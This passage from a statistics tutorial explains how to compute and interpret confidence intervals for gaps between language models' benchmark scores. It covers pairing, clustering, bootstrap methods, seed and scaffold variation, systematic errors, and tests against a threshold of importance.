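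How much pairing reduces the standard error varies a lot between comparisons. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) tested language models on 100 questions before and after extra training, and the paired standard errors were between 18% and 91% of the unpaired ones. The total scores alone don't determine the paired standard error. Scores of 725 and 695 out of 1,000 are compatible with a paired standard error from 0.54 to 2.41 points, depending on how many questions the models disagree on. The highest values exceed the unpaired 2.03 because pairing widens the interval when one model tends to succeed where the other fails, which is rare in practice.

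### The gaps that the data still allow

An analyst can test any hypothetical gap, not just zero. Greenland and colleagues explain that a 95% interval contains every gap whose test gives a p-value above 0.05. For A and B, the p-value is about 0.02 for a true gap of zero, 0.11 for 1 point, 1 for 3 points, 0.11 for 5 points and 0.02 again for 6 points. A true lead of 6 points therefore fits the data as well as no lead, so anyone who worries that A's lead is close to zero has as much reason to consider that it is close to 6.

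The intervals separate cases that the p-value runs together. These are the three versions of the comparison from earlier:

| Questions | Only A right | Only B right | Gap | p-value | 95% paired interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 19 | 13 | 3.0 | 0.29 | −2.5 to 8.5 |
| 1,000 | 95 | 65 | 3.0 | 0.018 | 0.5 to 5.5 |
| 100,000 | 8,150 | 7,850 | 0.3 | 0.018 | 0.05 to 0.55 |

The comparisons on 1,000 and 100,000 questions have the same p-value, but the lead could be as large as 5 points in the first, while the second rules out a lead much above half a point. On 200 questions, the difference could be anywhere from 2.5 points in B's favor to 8.5 points in A's.

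*Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compares asking a language model the same question several times with methods in which the model criticizes and revises its own answers, at equal cost. Each comparison uses 150 questions, and the paired confidence intervals extend 2.6 to 6.3 points on either side of the estimate. When a difference isn't significant, the paper reports how large a benefit the interval still allows.

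### Questions that come in groups

All the formulas so far assume independent items, but many benchmarks contain groups of related ones. A reading test may have a dozen questions about one passage, and a multilingual test may include the same question in ten languages. A model that misunderstands the passage will probably miss several of its questions, so a dozen questions about one passage carry less information than a dozen about different passages.

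Statisticians call such groups clusters. Miller's clustered standard error allows for them by adding up the deviations within each cluster before squaring. If $d_{i,c}$ is the difference between the models on question $i$ of cluster $c$, and $\bar{d}$ is the gap, then

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Big(\sum_i (d_{i,c} - \bar{d})\Big)^2}$$

The standard error is close to the ordinary paired one when the deviations within a passage are unrelated, because they partly cancel. It grows when they all have the same sign and add up, to the point where each passage counts as a single question. The formula assumes that clusters are independent, but it makes no assumption about how similar the questions within a cluster are.

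Miller measured the effect for single scores of Anthropic's models, using the same formula with scores in place of differences:

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM (mathematics in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
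| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

Precision grows with the square root of the number of items, so a ratio of 3.05 means that the 9,622 questions in DROP give only as much precision as about 1,030 independent ones. The ratio for a gap between two models may well be smaller, because a passage that is hard for both lowers both scores and so has little effect on the differences between them. But the ratio can also be large if one model does much better than the other on certain passages, so an analyst has to calculate it from the differences.

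Mild clustering would be enough to change the result for A and B. With equal clusters of $m$ questions, the variance grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between differences in the same cluster. Survey researchers call this factor the design effect. If the 1,000 questions came from 100 passages with ten questions each, and $\rho$ were 0.1, the variance would nearly double and the interval would include zero, running from −0.4 to 6.4.

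The correction is unreliable when there are few clusters. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested this on GSM-Symbolic, which generates many variants of each school mathematics question from a template. A small mathematics model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation across draws of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were ten variants from each of ten templates. The ordinary interval was about equally wide in both cases, so its coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value, fell from 99% to 51%. With ten templates, an interval that took the templates into account still had only 85% coverage, because ten are too few to estimate reliably how much templates differ.

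Qiu found an even worse case in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark with tasks from 12 software projects. When all 40 tasks in a sample came from one project, the cluster-based interval never contained the true score, since a single project gives no information about differences between projects. Qiu corrects for this by estimating $\rho$ from earlier results on the same benchmark and multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage back to between 93% and 98% on samples with few templates or projects.

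### Resampling instead of a formula

The bootstrap replaces the formula with simulation. For A and B, a computer picks 1,000 questions at random from the original 1,000, putting each one back after picking it, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the gap on this new set and repeats the procedure several thousand times. The middle 95% of the gaps form the interval. The resampling has to keep both models' results on a question together, or the benefit of pairing disappears. *TerraBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that work with data about the Earth, resamples 2,000 times for each comparison. It finds that Claude Sonnet 4.6 beats Qwen3.5-35B by 0.193 on its tool-use score, with an interval from 0.172 to 0.214.

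For a plain average over independent questions, the bootstrap gives the same answer more slowly. Its interval for A and B is again about 0.5 to 5.5. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the score is complicated. F1 counts as complicated because it is not an average of item scores. So does the overall score in *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, which resamples within each of its datasets and then averages across them. The bootstrap can also resample whole clusters. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) gave AI coding agents the same pull requests (proposed changes to software) five times each, and resampled pull requests rather than single attempts.

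A bootstrap resamples only the observed results, so if a model succeeds every time, every resample does too, and the interval shrinks to a point. *Fixed or Deleted?* warns that this does not mean certainty about new pull requests. In *MedSPOT* (2026), which tests whether models can operate medical software, several models completed none of the 216 tasks, so their bootstrap intervals ran from 0% to 0%. The paper wrongly takes this as confirmation that they fail "regardless of sampling variation". Wilson's interval, which is more suitable for such results, allows a true success rate of up to about 1.7%.

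### Benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items

The multiplier 1.96 comes from the normal curve, which the central limit theorem (CLT) makes a good approximation only when there are many items. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found that the usual 95% interval contains the true accuracy less than 95% of the time on small benchmarks. They picked 100 true accuracies at random between 0% and 100%, and for each one they simulated 200 benchmarks at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). Because they knew the true accuracy, they could count how often the intervals contained it.

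With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The same assumptions imply coverage of about 77% with ten questions and 50% with three. Much of the shortfall comes from scores of 0% or 100%, where $p(1-p)$ is zero and the interval has no width. With three questions, that happens half the time in this simulation. The bootstrap also did badly, even with 10,000 resamples.

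For a single score, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of two replacements. Wilson's interval, from 1927, keeps the normal curve but calculates the standard error from each candidate accuracy instead of from the observed one. The interval consists of the candidates that lie within 1.96 of their own standard errors of the observed score. The Bayesian alternative starts by treating all accuracies as equally plausible. After $k$ right answers out of $n$, the plausible accuracies follow a Beta($k+1$, $n-k+1$) distribution, and the interval is its middle 95%. The Clopper–Pearson interval, from 1934, guarantees at least 95% coverage but tends to be wider than necessary. On a benchmark of 20 questions, the methods give these results:

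| Method | 19 of 20 right | 20 of 20 right |
|---|---|---|
| Usual formula | 85.4% to 104.6% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 76.4% to 99.1% | 83.9% to 100% |
| Bayesian | 76.2% to 98.8% | 83.9% to 99.9% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 75.1% to 99.9% | 83.2% to 100% |

For two models tested on the same questions, they propose a Bayesian method that also accounts for the correlation between the models. The method draws 10,000 combinations of two accuracies and a correlation from a prior that gives more weight to positive correlations. It weights each combination by how probable it makes the four observed counts (both right, only A right, only B right, both wrong), then uses the middle 95% of the weighted accuracy gaps as the interval. In their simulations of small benchmarks, the intervals from every non-Bayesian method for paired comparisons contained the true gap much less often than their stated level.

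The simulations favour the Bayesian methods, though, because the simulated models came from the same priors that those methods assume. Bowyer and colleagues checked this by simulating other kinds of models. For single scores, the Bayesian intervals were then too wide on small benchmarks, so they erred on the side of caution. For paired comparisons, the Bayesian and the usual interval had very similar coverage when the two models were equally good, and the Bayesian advantage appeared as the true gap grew. People mostly need intervals when two models are close in ability, so using the usual paired formula may matter less in practice than the main result suggests.

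Arawjo (2026) reports in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that the Bayesian paired method gets worse beyond about 125 items. The likely reason is that with more data, hardly any of the 10,000 random combinations still fit. A simpler option for right-or-wrong answers on small benchmarks is the Bonett–Price interval, which adds 1 to each of the two disagreement counts and 2 to the number of questions before applying the usual paired formula. If two models have identical results on all 20 questions, the usual interval for the gap runs from 0 to 0, and the Bonett–Price interval runs from −12.6 to 12.6 points. For A and B on 1,000 questions, it still gives 0.5 to 5.5 points. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) tries a similar fix for the bootstrap, adding a few invented observations so that the interval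 can't shrink to zero width.

Bowyer and colleagues accept that the usual formula works on benchmarks with thousands of items. They deliberately give no exact cut-off, because the number of items needed depends on the accuracy and on the structure of the data.

### Overlapping intervals do not show a tie

The paired interval for the gap between A and B excludes zero, even though A's interval (69.7% to 75.3%) and B's (66.6% to 72.4%) overlap a good deal. Charts of benchmark results usually give each model its own error bar, and readers compare models by checking whether the bars overlap, so they can miss a difference like this one.

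This is because two separate intervals do not overlap only if the gap exceeds the sum of their half-widths, here 5.6 points. In an unpaired test, a gap of 4.0 points is enough for significance, because independent errors partly cancel, and in a paired test 2.5 points is enough. Judging by overlap therefore requires a lead more than twice as large as the paired test does. Arawjo's blog post *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* notes that two 95% intervals that just touch correspond to a p-value of about 0.006, not 0.05.

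If two models' confidence intervals don't overlap, the gap between them is significant. This is because the standard error of the gap can never be larger than the sum of the two models' standard errors, however their results are correlated. *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a guide to surveys of mothers' and children's health, gives this rule and warns that a gap can also be significant when the intervals overlap.

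Recent AI papers often conclude from overlapping intervals that a difference is not significant, although overlap doesn't establish this. MÖVE treats models as "statistically indistinguishable" from the leader if they reach past the lower end of the leader's interval. MedSPOT infers from the overlap between Qwen3-VL (29.0% to 41.1%) and UI-TARS (24.3% to 37.4%) that their order is not significant. That may well be true, since the gap is only about 4 points on 216 tasks, but confirming it would require a paired analysis.

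Checking whether two separate intervals overlap can miss a difference that a paired test detects. In *XREPOTEST*, Le Quang, Cao Van and colleagues (2026) asked language models to write tests for existing software, and reported both separate intervals and McNemar's test, which is paired. On Rust code, with the surrounding file in the prompt, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's tests passed 21.2% of the time (18.6% to 23.8%) and GPT-5.2's passed 17.9% of the time (15.5% to 20.4%). These intervals overlap, so the two models are not distinguishable by the paper's own criterion, but McNemar's test on the same results gives p = 0.0013.

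Checking intervals for overlap and running paired tests gave nearly the same result in *AusClinBench* (2026), which tested 28 models on Australian clinical policy. Of the 378 pairs of models, 155 had intervals that didn't overlap, and 154 differed significantly in paired tests. But those tests used Holm's correction, which requires much smaller p-values when there are hundreds of comparisons. That strictness seems to have roughly offset the extra sensitivity of pairing, and there is no reason to expect the two to balance on another benchmark.

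One workaround is to plot narrower intervals. *Rate adaptive pacing in people with chronic heart failure*, a medical review, uses 84% intervals because two of them just touch when p is about 0.05. This relationship holds only for unpaired comparisons with similar standard errors, so checking for overlap is still too strict for models tested on the same questions.

Bars that show one standard error in each direction, which Arawjo's post describes as very common in AI labs' charts, cause the opposite mistake. A's bar would run from 71.1% to 73.9% and B's from 68.0% to 71.0%, so A would appear clearly ahead. When two such bars just touch, the unpaired p-value is about 0.16. The same data can look like a clear win or a tie depending on the kind of bar, which many charts don't label. It is simpler to plot the gap with its paired interval and check whether the interval includes zero.

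### The 95% describes the method

Before anyone has seen the data, the method for computing a 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of producing one that contains the true gap. Once the interval is 0.5 to 5.5, the true gap is either in it or not, and the theory behind confidence intervals provides no probability for either case. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* uses the term Fundamental Confidence Fallacy for the mistake of reading this interval as a 95% probability that A's true lead is between 0.5 and 5.5. Lytsy and colleagues found this misreading in every group that researchers have studied, including people with long experience and a good deal of training. *The Bayesian lens and Bayesian blinkers* argues that the meaning of an interval becomes "impossible to describe" once numbers have replaced the formula.

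The gap on a second set of 1,000 questions would fall inside the first set's 95% interval only about 83% of the time on average, because the second set would have its own sampling error. *A "Significant" Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* also warns against reading the interval as a range that will contain 95% of future results.

Arawjo's post calls the distinction between coverage and probability pedantic and largely irrelevant to practical decisions. This view has some merit, because a Bayesian 95% interval does have a 95% probability of containing the true gap, and its limits are nearly the same as the ordinary interval's when there is plenty of data and the prior treats all gaps as equally plausible.

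But that prior can be badly wrong, as it was for the lab with 900 useless changes and 100 useful ones. About 950 of its 1,000 intervals contain the true gap, but the lab will mostly look at the significant results, and about 40% of those are false alarms. The interval for a false alarm always misses, because the true gap is zero and a significant result has an interval that excludes zero. A few of the other intervals miss too, so only about 57% of the "95%" intervals for significant results contain the true gap. The loose reading does little harm for a single comparison, planned in advance, between two models that could plausibly differ by several points, but it does a lot when somebody has picked the comparison out of many because it came out significant.

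## Variation that an interval over items leaves out

The interval of 0.5 to 5.5 points for A's lead shows only how much the gap could change with other questions of the same kind. It applies to two finished models, tested in one particular way, and may be enough for someone who has to choose between them now. A lab that wants to know whether A's training method beats B's needs a wider interval, because repeating the training would produce a slightly different model with a different score. A company with many kinds of work also needs a wider interval, because A may lead on this benchmark and trail on another.

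### Asking the same question twice

A second pass through a benchmark usually gives a different score. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They tested three models in 12 configurations, with ten passes per configuration. Each configuration's best and worst scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, so they warn that an improvement of 2 or 3 points in a single pass may be luck.

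An interval over items already includes this variation, even if the model answered each question only once. Miller splits the variance of a benchmark score into two parts, which for $K$ answers per item gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{K}\right)$$

As before, $x$ is the model's long-run average on an item, so $\operatorname{Var}(x)$ is large when some items are much harder than others. $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of single attempts at item $i$. With one answer per item, the spread of the item scores reflects both variances. DeepSWE-preview, one of the models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, scored 31.4% with a standard deviation of 1.0 points between passes. The usual formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points for that score on 500 tasks.

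More answers per item reduce only the second part. In Miller's example, the items are right-or-wrong and $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so $\operatorname{Var}(x)$ is 1/12 and the average of $\sigma_i^2$ is 1/6:

| Answers per item | Variance per item | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/12 + 1/6 = 1/4 | none |
| 2 | 1/12 + 1/12 = 1/6 | a third |
| 4 | 1/12 + 1/24 = 1/8 | a half |
| 6 | 1/12 + 1/36 = 1/9 | five ninths |
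| no limit | 1/12 | two thirds |

When a system answers each of 1,000 questions four times, the 4,000 results are not independent. The analyst therefore has to average the four results for each question and calculate the standard error from those 1,000 averages.

Repetition helps more in a paired comparison, because pairing has already removed most of the variation in difficulty, leaving mostly the randomness of the answers. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimated the noise from item choice and from random answers for a large number of model pairs. On MATH500, a mathematics benchmark, the standard error from item choice was typically less than half the standard error from random answers. If the ratio were exactly a half for A and B, four answers per question would cut the standard error of their gap from 1.26 to about 0.80 points. With the same 3-point gap, the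 interval would run from 1.4 to 4.6.

Miller advises against removing the randomness by setting the model's temperature (the setting that controls how random its answers are) to zero. On a true-or-false question, a model at temperature zero always gives the answer it previously gave more often, so every $x$ becomes 0 or 1. In the example above, $\operatorname{Var}(x)$ rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance is the same as for one random answer, but repetition can no longer reduce it. The setting can also change the score. DeepSWE-preview fell from 31.4% to 20.4% at temperature zero, and its results still varied between passes because the software that runs such models isn't perfectly repeatable.

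Some evaluators make the opposite mistake and calculate an interval from repeated passes alone. Wang criticises the paper that introduced Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents at a computer's command line, for doing this. Suppose an agent solved 70% of the benchmark's 89 tasks, and solved the same ones on every pass. An interval from repeated passes would have zero width, but the standard error from the choice of tasks would be 4.9 points. The narrow interval is correct only for someone interested only in those 89 tasks.

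### Training the models again

Training starts from random values and usually takes the data in random order. A number called the seed determines these choices, and a different seed gives a different model. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, describe the result with a model of two levels, seeds and items. The measured score of training run $s$ with method $g$ is

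$$\hat\theta_{g,s} = \mu_g + a_{g,s} + e_{g,s}$$

where $\mu_g$ is the method's average over all possible training runs, $a_{g,s}$ is the luck of this particular run, with variance $\sigma_g^2$, and $e_{g,s}$ is the error from testing on a limited number of items, with average variance $v_g$. If each method has $R$ training runs and every run gets its own fresh sample of items, the variance of the gap between the two averages is

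$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{gap}) = \frac{\sigma_A^2 + v_A + \sigma_B^2 + v_B}{R}$$

A longer benchmark reduces only $v_A$ and $v_B$. The $\sigma^2$ terms shrink only with more training runs.

All runs usually use the same items, so much of the item error cancels in the gap, as it does for A and B. Suppose a lab trained each of them once, and scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. If we use the gap to compare training methods, its standard error is $\sqrt{1.26^2 + 1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.9$ points, and the interval is −0.7 to 6.7 instead of 0.5 to 5.5. Even with 100,000 questions and the same rate of disagreement, the standard error would still be about 1.4 points.

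Knopov and Shvai simulated how often a confidence interval misses the true gap between two methods when it leaves out variation between seeds. They scored the methods by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The two methods were equally good, and all runs shared one test set. When scores varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.01, 95% intervals from a bootstrap that resampled only the items contained the true gap about 53% of the time. More training runs didn't help, because the interval narrowed about as fast as the error did.

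Their alternative is a two-level bootstrap, which resamples the training runs within each method as well as the items. Its intervals covered the true gap 84% of the time with two runs per method and 94% to 95% with five to eight. Two runs are too few because half of all resamples contain the same run twice, which makes the variation between runs look half as large as it is. When the standard deviation between seeds was only 0.002, coverage was 98% to 100%, so the intervals were wider than necessary.

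For three runs or fewer, Knopov and Shvai recommend an interval based on the t-distribution, which allows for how unreliable an estimate of spread is when it comes from only two or three values. In a real comparison of two ways to train an image model, with two runs each, the two-level bootstrap gives a 95% interval of −0.005 to 0.016 for the gap in AUROC. The t-based interval is much wider, from −0.032 to 0.043, even though its nominal level is only 90%.

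Nobody can guess the variation between seeds from the size of a benchmark or the type of model. Knopov and Shvai analysed 25 copies of the language model BERT, each trained from scratch with its own seed and then fine-tuned (trained further) on three language tasks:

| Task | Items | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 9,815 | 84.3% | 0.002 (0.2 points) |
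| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 872 | 92.0% | 0.005 (0.5 points) |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 277 | 62.8% | 0.061 (6.1 points) |

MNLI and RTE test much the same skill, but the random seed affects scores about thirty times as much on RTE, where fine-tuning is unstable. The choice of items gives a single model's RTE score a standard error of 2.9 points, less than half the standard deviation between seeds.

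Each training run also has to include every random stage that the methods would repeat in practice. On all three tasks, the fine-tuning seed contributed more variation than the pretraining seed. A lab that fine-tunes one copy of BERT many times learns how its fine-tuning method performs on that copy, but less about how it would perform on another.

### Other languages and other benchmarks

When a leaderboard averages over many tasks, the choice of tasks is another source of variation. Sälevä and colleagues tested four language models on answering questions in a dozen languages. Each model's F1 scores had a standard deviation of 5 to 12 points across languages. Within a single language, randomness in the model's answers and the choice of questions together accounted for a standard deviation of only 0.7 to 1.5 points on average.

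This matters because a language that is hard for one model is not always equally hard for the others. The gap between Clarus-7B and TowerInstruct-7B was about 21 points in Thai and about 6 points in the other direction in German. Both gaps were significant, but neither would help predict the result in Swahili.

In the study of names, Glot500 scored 2.0 points higher when one model learned from all 61 datasets together than when a separate model learned from each. This lead was 3.97 standard errors from zero with the datasets fixed, but only 1.35 when Sälevä and colleagues drew ten datasets at a time. Their conclusion that fixed benchmarks understate the uncertainty is right in general, but most of this drop comes from using fewer datasets. A rough calculation from their figures suggests that the lead would still be about three standard errors from zero if the choice of datasets varied but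 their number stayed at 61. For Glot500's 12-point lead over mBERT, the same calculation gives about 8 standard errors instead of 41.70, so most of the uncertainty in that lead comes from the choice of datasets.

Whether to resample languages depends on the purpose of the comparison. A company that serves customers in exactly the tested languages can treat them as fixed. Someone who wants to say that one model is better at multilingual work in general has to treat the tested languages as a sample of the ones that matter. That is a strong assumption when researchers chose them because data were available.

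This calculation isn't possible for A and B because they were evaluated on only one benchmark. Knopov and Shvai point out that resampling a benchmark's items cannot show how the benchmark differs from the work people care about. Measuring that difference requires results on several benchmarks.

### The same models in a different setup

An agent's score depends on the computer it works on. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports an experiment that ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and changed only the computing resources. The score was 6 points higher with no resource limits than under the strictest setting, which stopped a task the moment it exceeded its recommended allocation. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the increase mostly prevented crashes on tasks that the model would have failed anyway. Beyond that, it allowed approaches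 that could not otherwise have worked, such as installing large software packages. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.5 points.

A change that shifts both models' scores equally doesn't affect the difference between them, but models respond differently. On one Terminal-Bench task, some models begin by installing a standard set of data-analysis packages and run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need far less memory. A tight memory limit therefore favours the second approach, and a generous limit removes that advantage.

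The scaffold, which is the software that gives a model its tools and passes the results back to it, can matter even more. Bjarnason and colleagues tested Devstral-2 and DeepSWE-preview with two scaffolds, and Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists two Gemini models that Google released three months apart, each with two scaffolds:

| Comparison | Scaffold | Scores | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2 and DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 63.5% and 31.4% | 32.1 points |
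| Devstral-2 and DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 34.9% and 34.4% | 0.5 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Terminus 2 | 73.9% and 65.6% | 8.3 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 65.8% and 65.8% | 0.0 points |

For Devstral-2 and DeepSWE-preview, even an unpaired interval from a single pass would extend only about 6 points on either side of each gap. Anyone who saw only one row would have a precise estimate of that gap but no indication of the gap in the other row.

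*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites independent monitoring of SWE-bench Verified in which changing only the scaffold shifted GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. On SWE-bench Pro, adding a single search tool reversed the ranking of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

Scores on plain question-and-answer tests also depend on setup, though small benchmarks make the effect hard to separate from chance. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence that changing a prompt's formatting can strongly affect open models even when the meaning stays the same. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) compared two evaluation programs on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition math problems. R1-Distill-1.5B scored 26.6% with both, but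 S1.1-7B scored 22.2% with one and 17.7% with the other, which doubled the gap between the two models. However, the test was three passes through 30 questions, so S1.1-7B's change amounts to only four answers out of 90.

When a language model grades the answers, a new version of the judge can change the result. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had successive versions of three judges score the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations. A uniform shift like that cancels if the same version of the judge grades both systems, but not if someone compares A's grade from last year with B's from today. No correction can repair the scores from Mistral-Small 3.2. It gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed from the previous version.

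An evaluator could test A and B in several reasonable setups and include the variation between setups in the interval, much as Knopov and Shvai include the variation between training runs. An interval from a single setup applies only to that setup.

### Errors that more data would not reduce

A flaw in the comparison can affect every sample in the same way. If a tenth of a benchmark's items are faulty, about a tenth of the items in each bootstrap sample will be faulty too, and the interval will narrow around the wrong value as the benchmark grows.

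Wrong answer keys are the simplest case. On one task in Terminal-Bench 2.0, the instructions asked for a query in one database language and the automatic check expected another, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail. Version 2.1 (Terminal-Bench, 2026) fixed 28 of the 89 tasks. Some had contradictory instructions, some had resource limits too tight for a valid solution, and others depended on outside software that had since changed. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, gained 12.1 points with the model Opus 4.6, the most of any agent and model combination tested. The repairs therefore changed the gaps between combinations as well as their scores.

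A model can also do well because the test items, or solutions to them, were in its training data. Terminal-Bench removed two tasks from a later version because their solutions had become public. The effect of such leaks on scores is harder to measure, but a fresh test gives some indication. Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, on AIME'24 and on the following year's problems, AIME'25. The LIMR method raised a model's score from 20.7% to 30.7% on the older problems, but on the newer ones the score fell from 8.7% to 7.8%. Another method, Oat-Zero, added 7.3 points on the older problems and 0.1 on the newer ones.

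Hochlehnert and colleagues call this overfitting, which can happen without a leak. Developers who choose among training settings by checking AIME'24 scores would produce the same pattern. In either case, AIME'24 was no longer a fair sample of competition problems for these models, and an interval calculated from it would not show this.

Unequal tuning is probably the hardest flaw for outsiders to detect. A developer may spend weeks tuning the prompt and settings for its own model, then run the rival on its default settings. The developers of OpenRS, a set of small reasoning models, reported gains of 10 to 15 points on AIME and other benchmarks over R1-Distill, the model they started from. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran both on the same software and hardware, chose suitable settings for each, and found no significant improvement. On AIME'24, R1-Distill scored 28.7% and the three OpenRS models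 scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%.

Equal treatment isn't always easy to define. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which introduces two coding models, tests them in the developer's own scaffold with some tasks repaired, but takes most rivals' scores from the rivals' own announcements. The report says this is to avoid bias, and the reason has some merit, since a rival could do badly in a scaffold built for another model. But the scores then come from different setups, so the gap between them includes the effect of those differences.

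### The interval as a lower bound

Given these errors, one could object that sampling intervals mislead readers, who will take them for the whole uncertainty. If a different scaffold can turn a 32-point lead into a tie, an interval of plus or minus 2.5 points may do more harm than good. The objection is strongest for large benchmarks, such as the one with 100,000 questions. The gap there was 0.3 points, with an interval of 0.05 to 0.55, but a few hundred wrong answer keys could account for the entire lead.

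The usual reply is that the interval is a lower bound on the uncertainty. Anthropic says the effects of computing resources "stack on top of" the sampling error, and suggests being skeptical of leads below 3 points on agent benchmarks unless both models had the same documented setup. If A and B had run on different machines, and this could have moved the gap by up to 2 points either way, the range to consider would be −1.5 to 7.5 points.

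An interval for sampling error alone is still useful as a lower bound on the uncertainty. If it includes zero, the data don't establish which model is better, and we can conclude this without investigating the scaffold. If it excludes zero, as it does for A and B, the next step is to check the setup, the answer keys and the effort that went into each model.

The bound applies only to the interval's width, though, not its position. The squares of independent standard errors add, so a further standard error of 0.5 points would raise the standard error for A and B only from 1.26 to 1.36 points. A systematic error, however, shifts the whole interval by its full amount. It can also hide a difference, so repairing a benchmark's faulty items may turn an undecided comparison into a clear one.

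We can calculate limits for some systematic errors. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure issues. Depending on the results for the other 23, the score on the full set could fall anywhere within a range of 4.6 points. Errors from leaked items or unequal effort can't be bounded this way, and only a fresh test or an equal setup can expose them.

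## Testing a gap against a threshold of importance instead of zero

Few decisions depend on whether a lead is exactly zero, although people usually compare a gap with zero. Suppose a company uses model B and worked out, before anyone tested the models, that switching to model A would be worthwhile only if A's true lead exceeds 2 percentage points. This 2-point lead is the company's threshold of importance, written δ. The company needs to know whether the true gap is above 2 points or between −2 and 2, and whether the data are good enough to tell.

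### Four intervals against 2 points

The quickest way to test a gap against the threshold of importance, δ, is to compare the gap's 95% confidence interval with δ. In each of the four comparisons below, the models disagree on 16% of the questions, and only the number of questions and the size of the gap vary.

| Questions | Gap | 95% interval | Compared with zero | Compared with 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
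| 1,000 | 3.0 | 0.5 to 5.5 | significant | undecided |
| 10,000 | 3.0 | 2.2 to 3.8 | significant | important |
| 10,000 | 0.9 | 0.1 to 1.7 | significant | negligible |
| 200 | 3.0 | −2.5 to 8.5 | not significant | undecided |

On the original 1,000 questions, the data are consistent with a lead of 1 point, which is too small to justify the switch, and with a lead of 5 points, which is large enough. If the gap stays at 3.0 on 10,000 questions, the whole interval is above 2, so the company should switch. A gap of 0.9 on 10,000 questions is also significant, with p ≈ 0.024, but the whole interval is below 2, so the company should keep B. On 200 questions, either model could be ahead by more than 2 points.

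Three of the four gaps are significant, and they lead to three different conclusions about the switch. A gap can also be negligible without being significant. For example, a gap of 0.3 points on 10,000 questions has an interval of −0.5 to 1.1, which includes zero.

*NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, reports gaps that are statistically significant but negligible by its own standard. Four models, including Gemini 3.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored significantly differently in the two languages, but by at most 4.8 points, which is below the benchmark's threshold of 10. A check on 900 matched pairs of puzzles also put all the models within that threshold. This result depends on the size of the threshold. If δ were 5 points, a gap of 4.8 would count as negligible only if its confidence interval ended within 0.2 points of the estimate, which is impossible with 900 pairs.

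### Testing whether the lead exceeds δ

A minimum-effect test turns the "important" verdict into a formal procedure. Its null hypothesis is that A's true lead is δ or less, so rejecting it shows that the lead is greater than δ. The steps are:

1. Fix δ and the significance level α before seeing the data.
2. Calculate the gap $g$ and its paired standard error.
3. Measure how far the gap lies above δ, in standard errors: $z = \dfrac{g - \delta}{SE}$
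4. Find the area under the standard normal curve above $z$. This is the p-value, and the test rejects the null hypothesis if it is below α.

For the 3-point gap on 1,000 questions, $z = (3.0 - 2.0)/1.26 \approx 0.79$ and p ≈ 0.21, so the data don't show that A's lead exceeds 2 points. With 10,000 questions, the standard error falls to 0.40, $z$ rises to about 2.5, and p ≈ 0.006.

The null hypothesis covers every true lead of 2 points or less, but the calculation uses only a lead of exactly 2. Hong, Lim and Bae (2026) explain in *Beyond Point Estimates* why this is enough for tests of this kind. A smaller true lead would produce a large observed gap less often, so if the false alarm rate is 5% at a lead of exactly 2, it is lower at every smaller lead.

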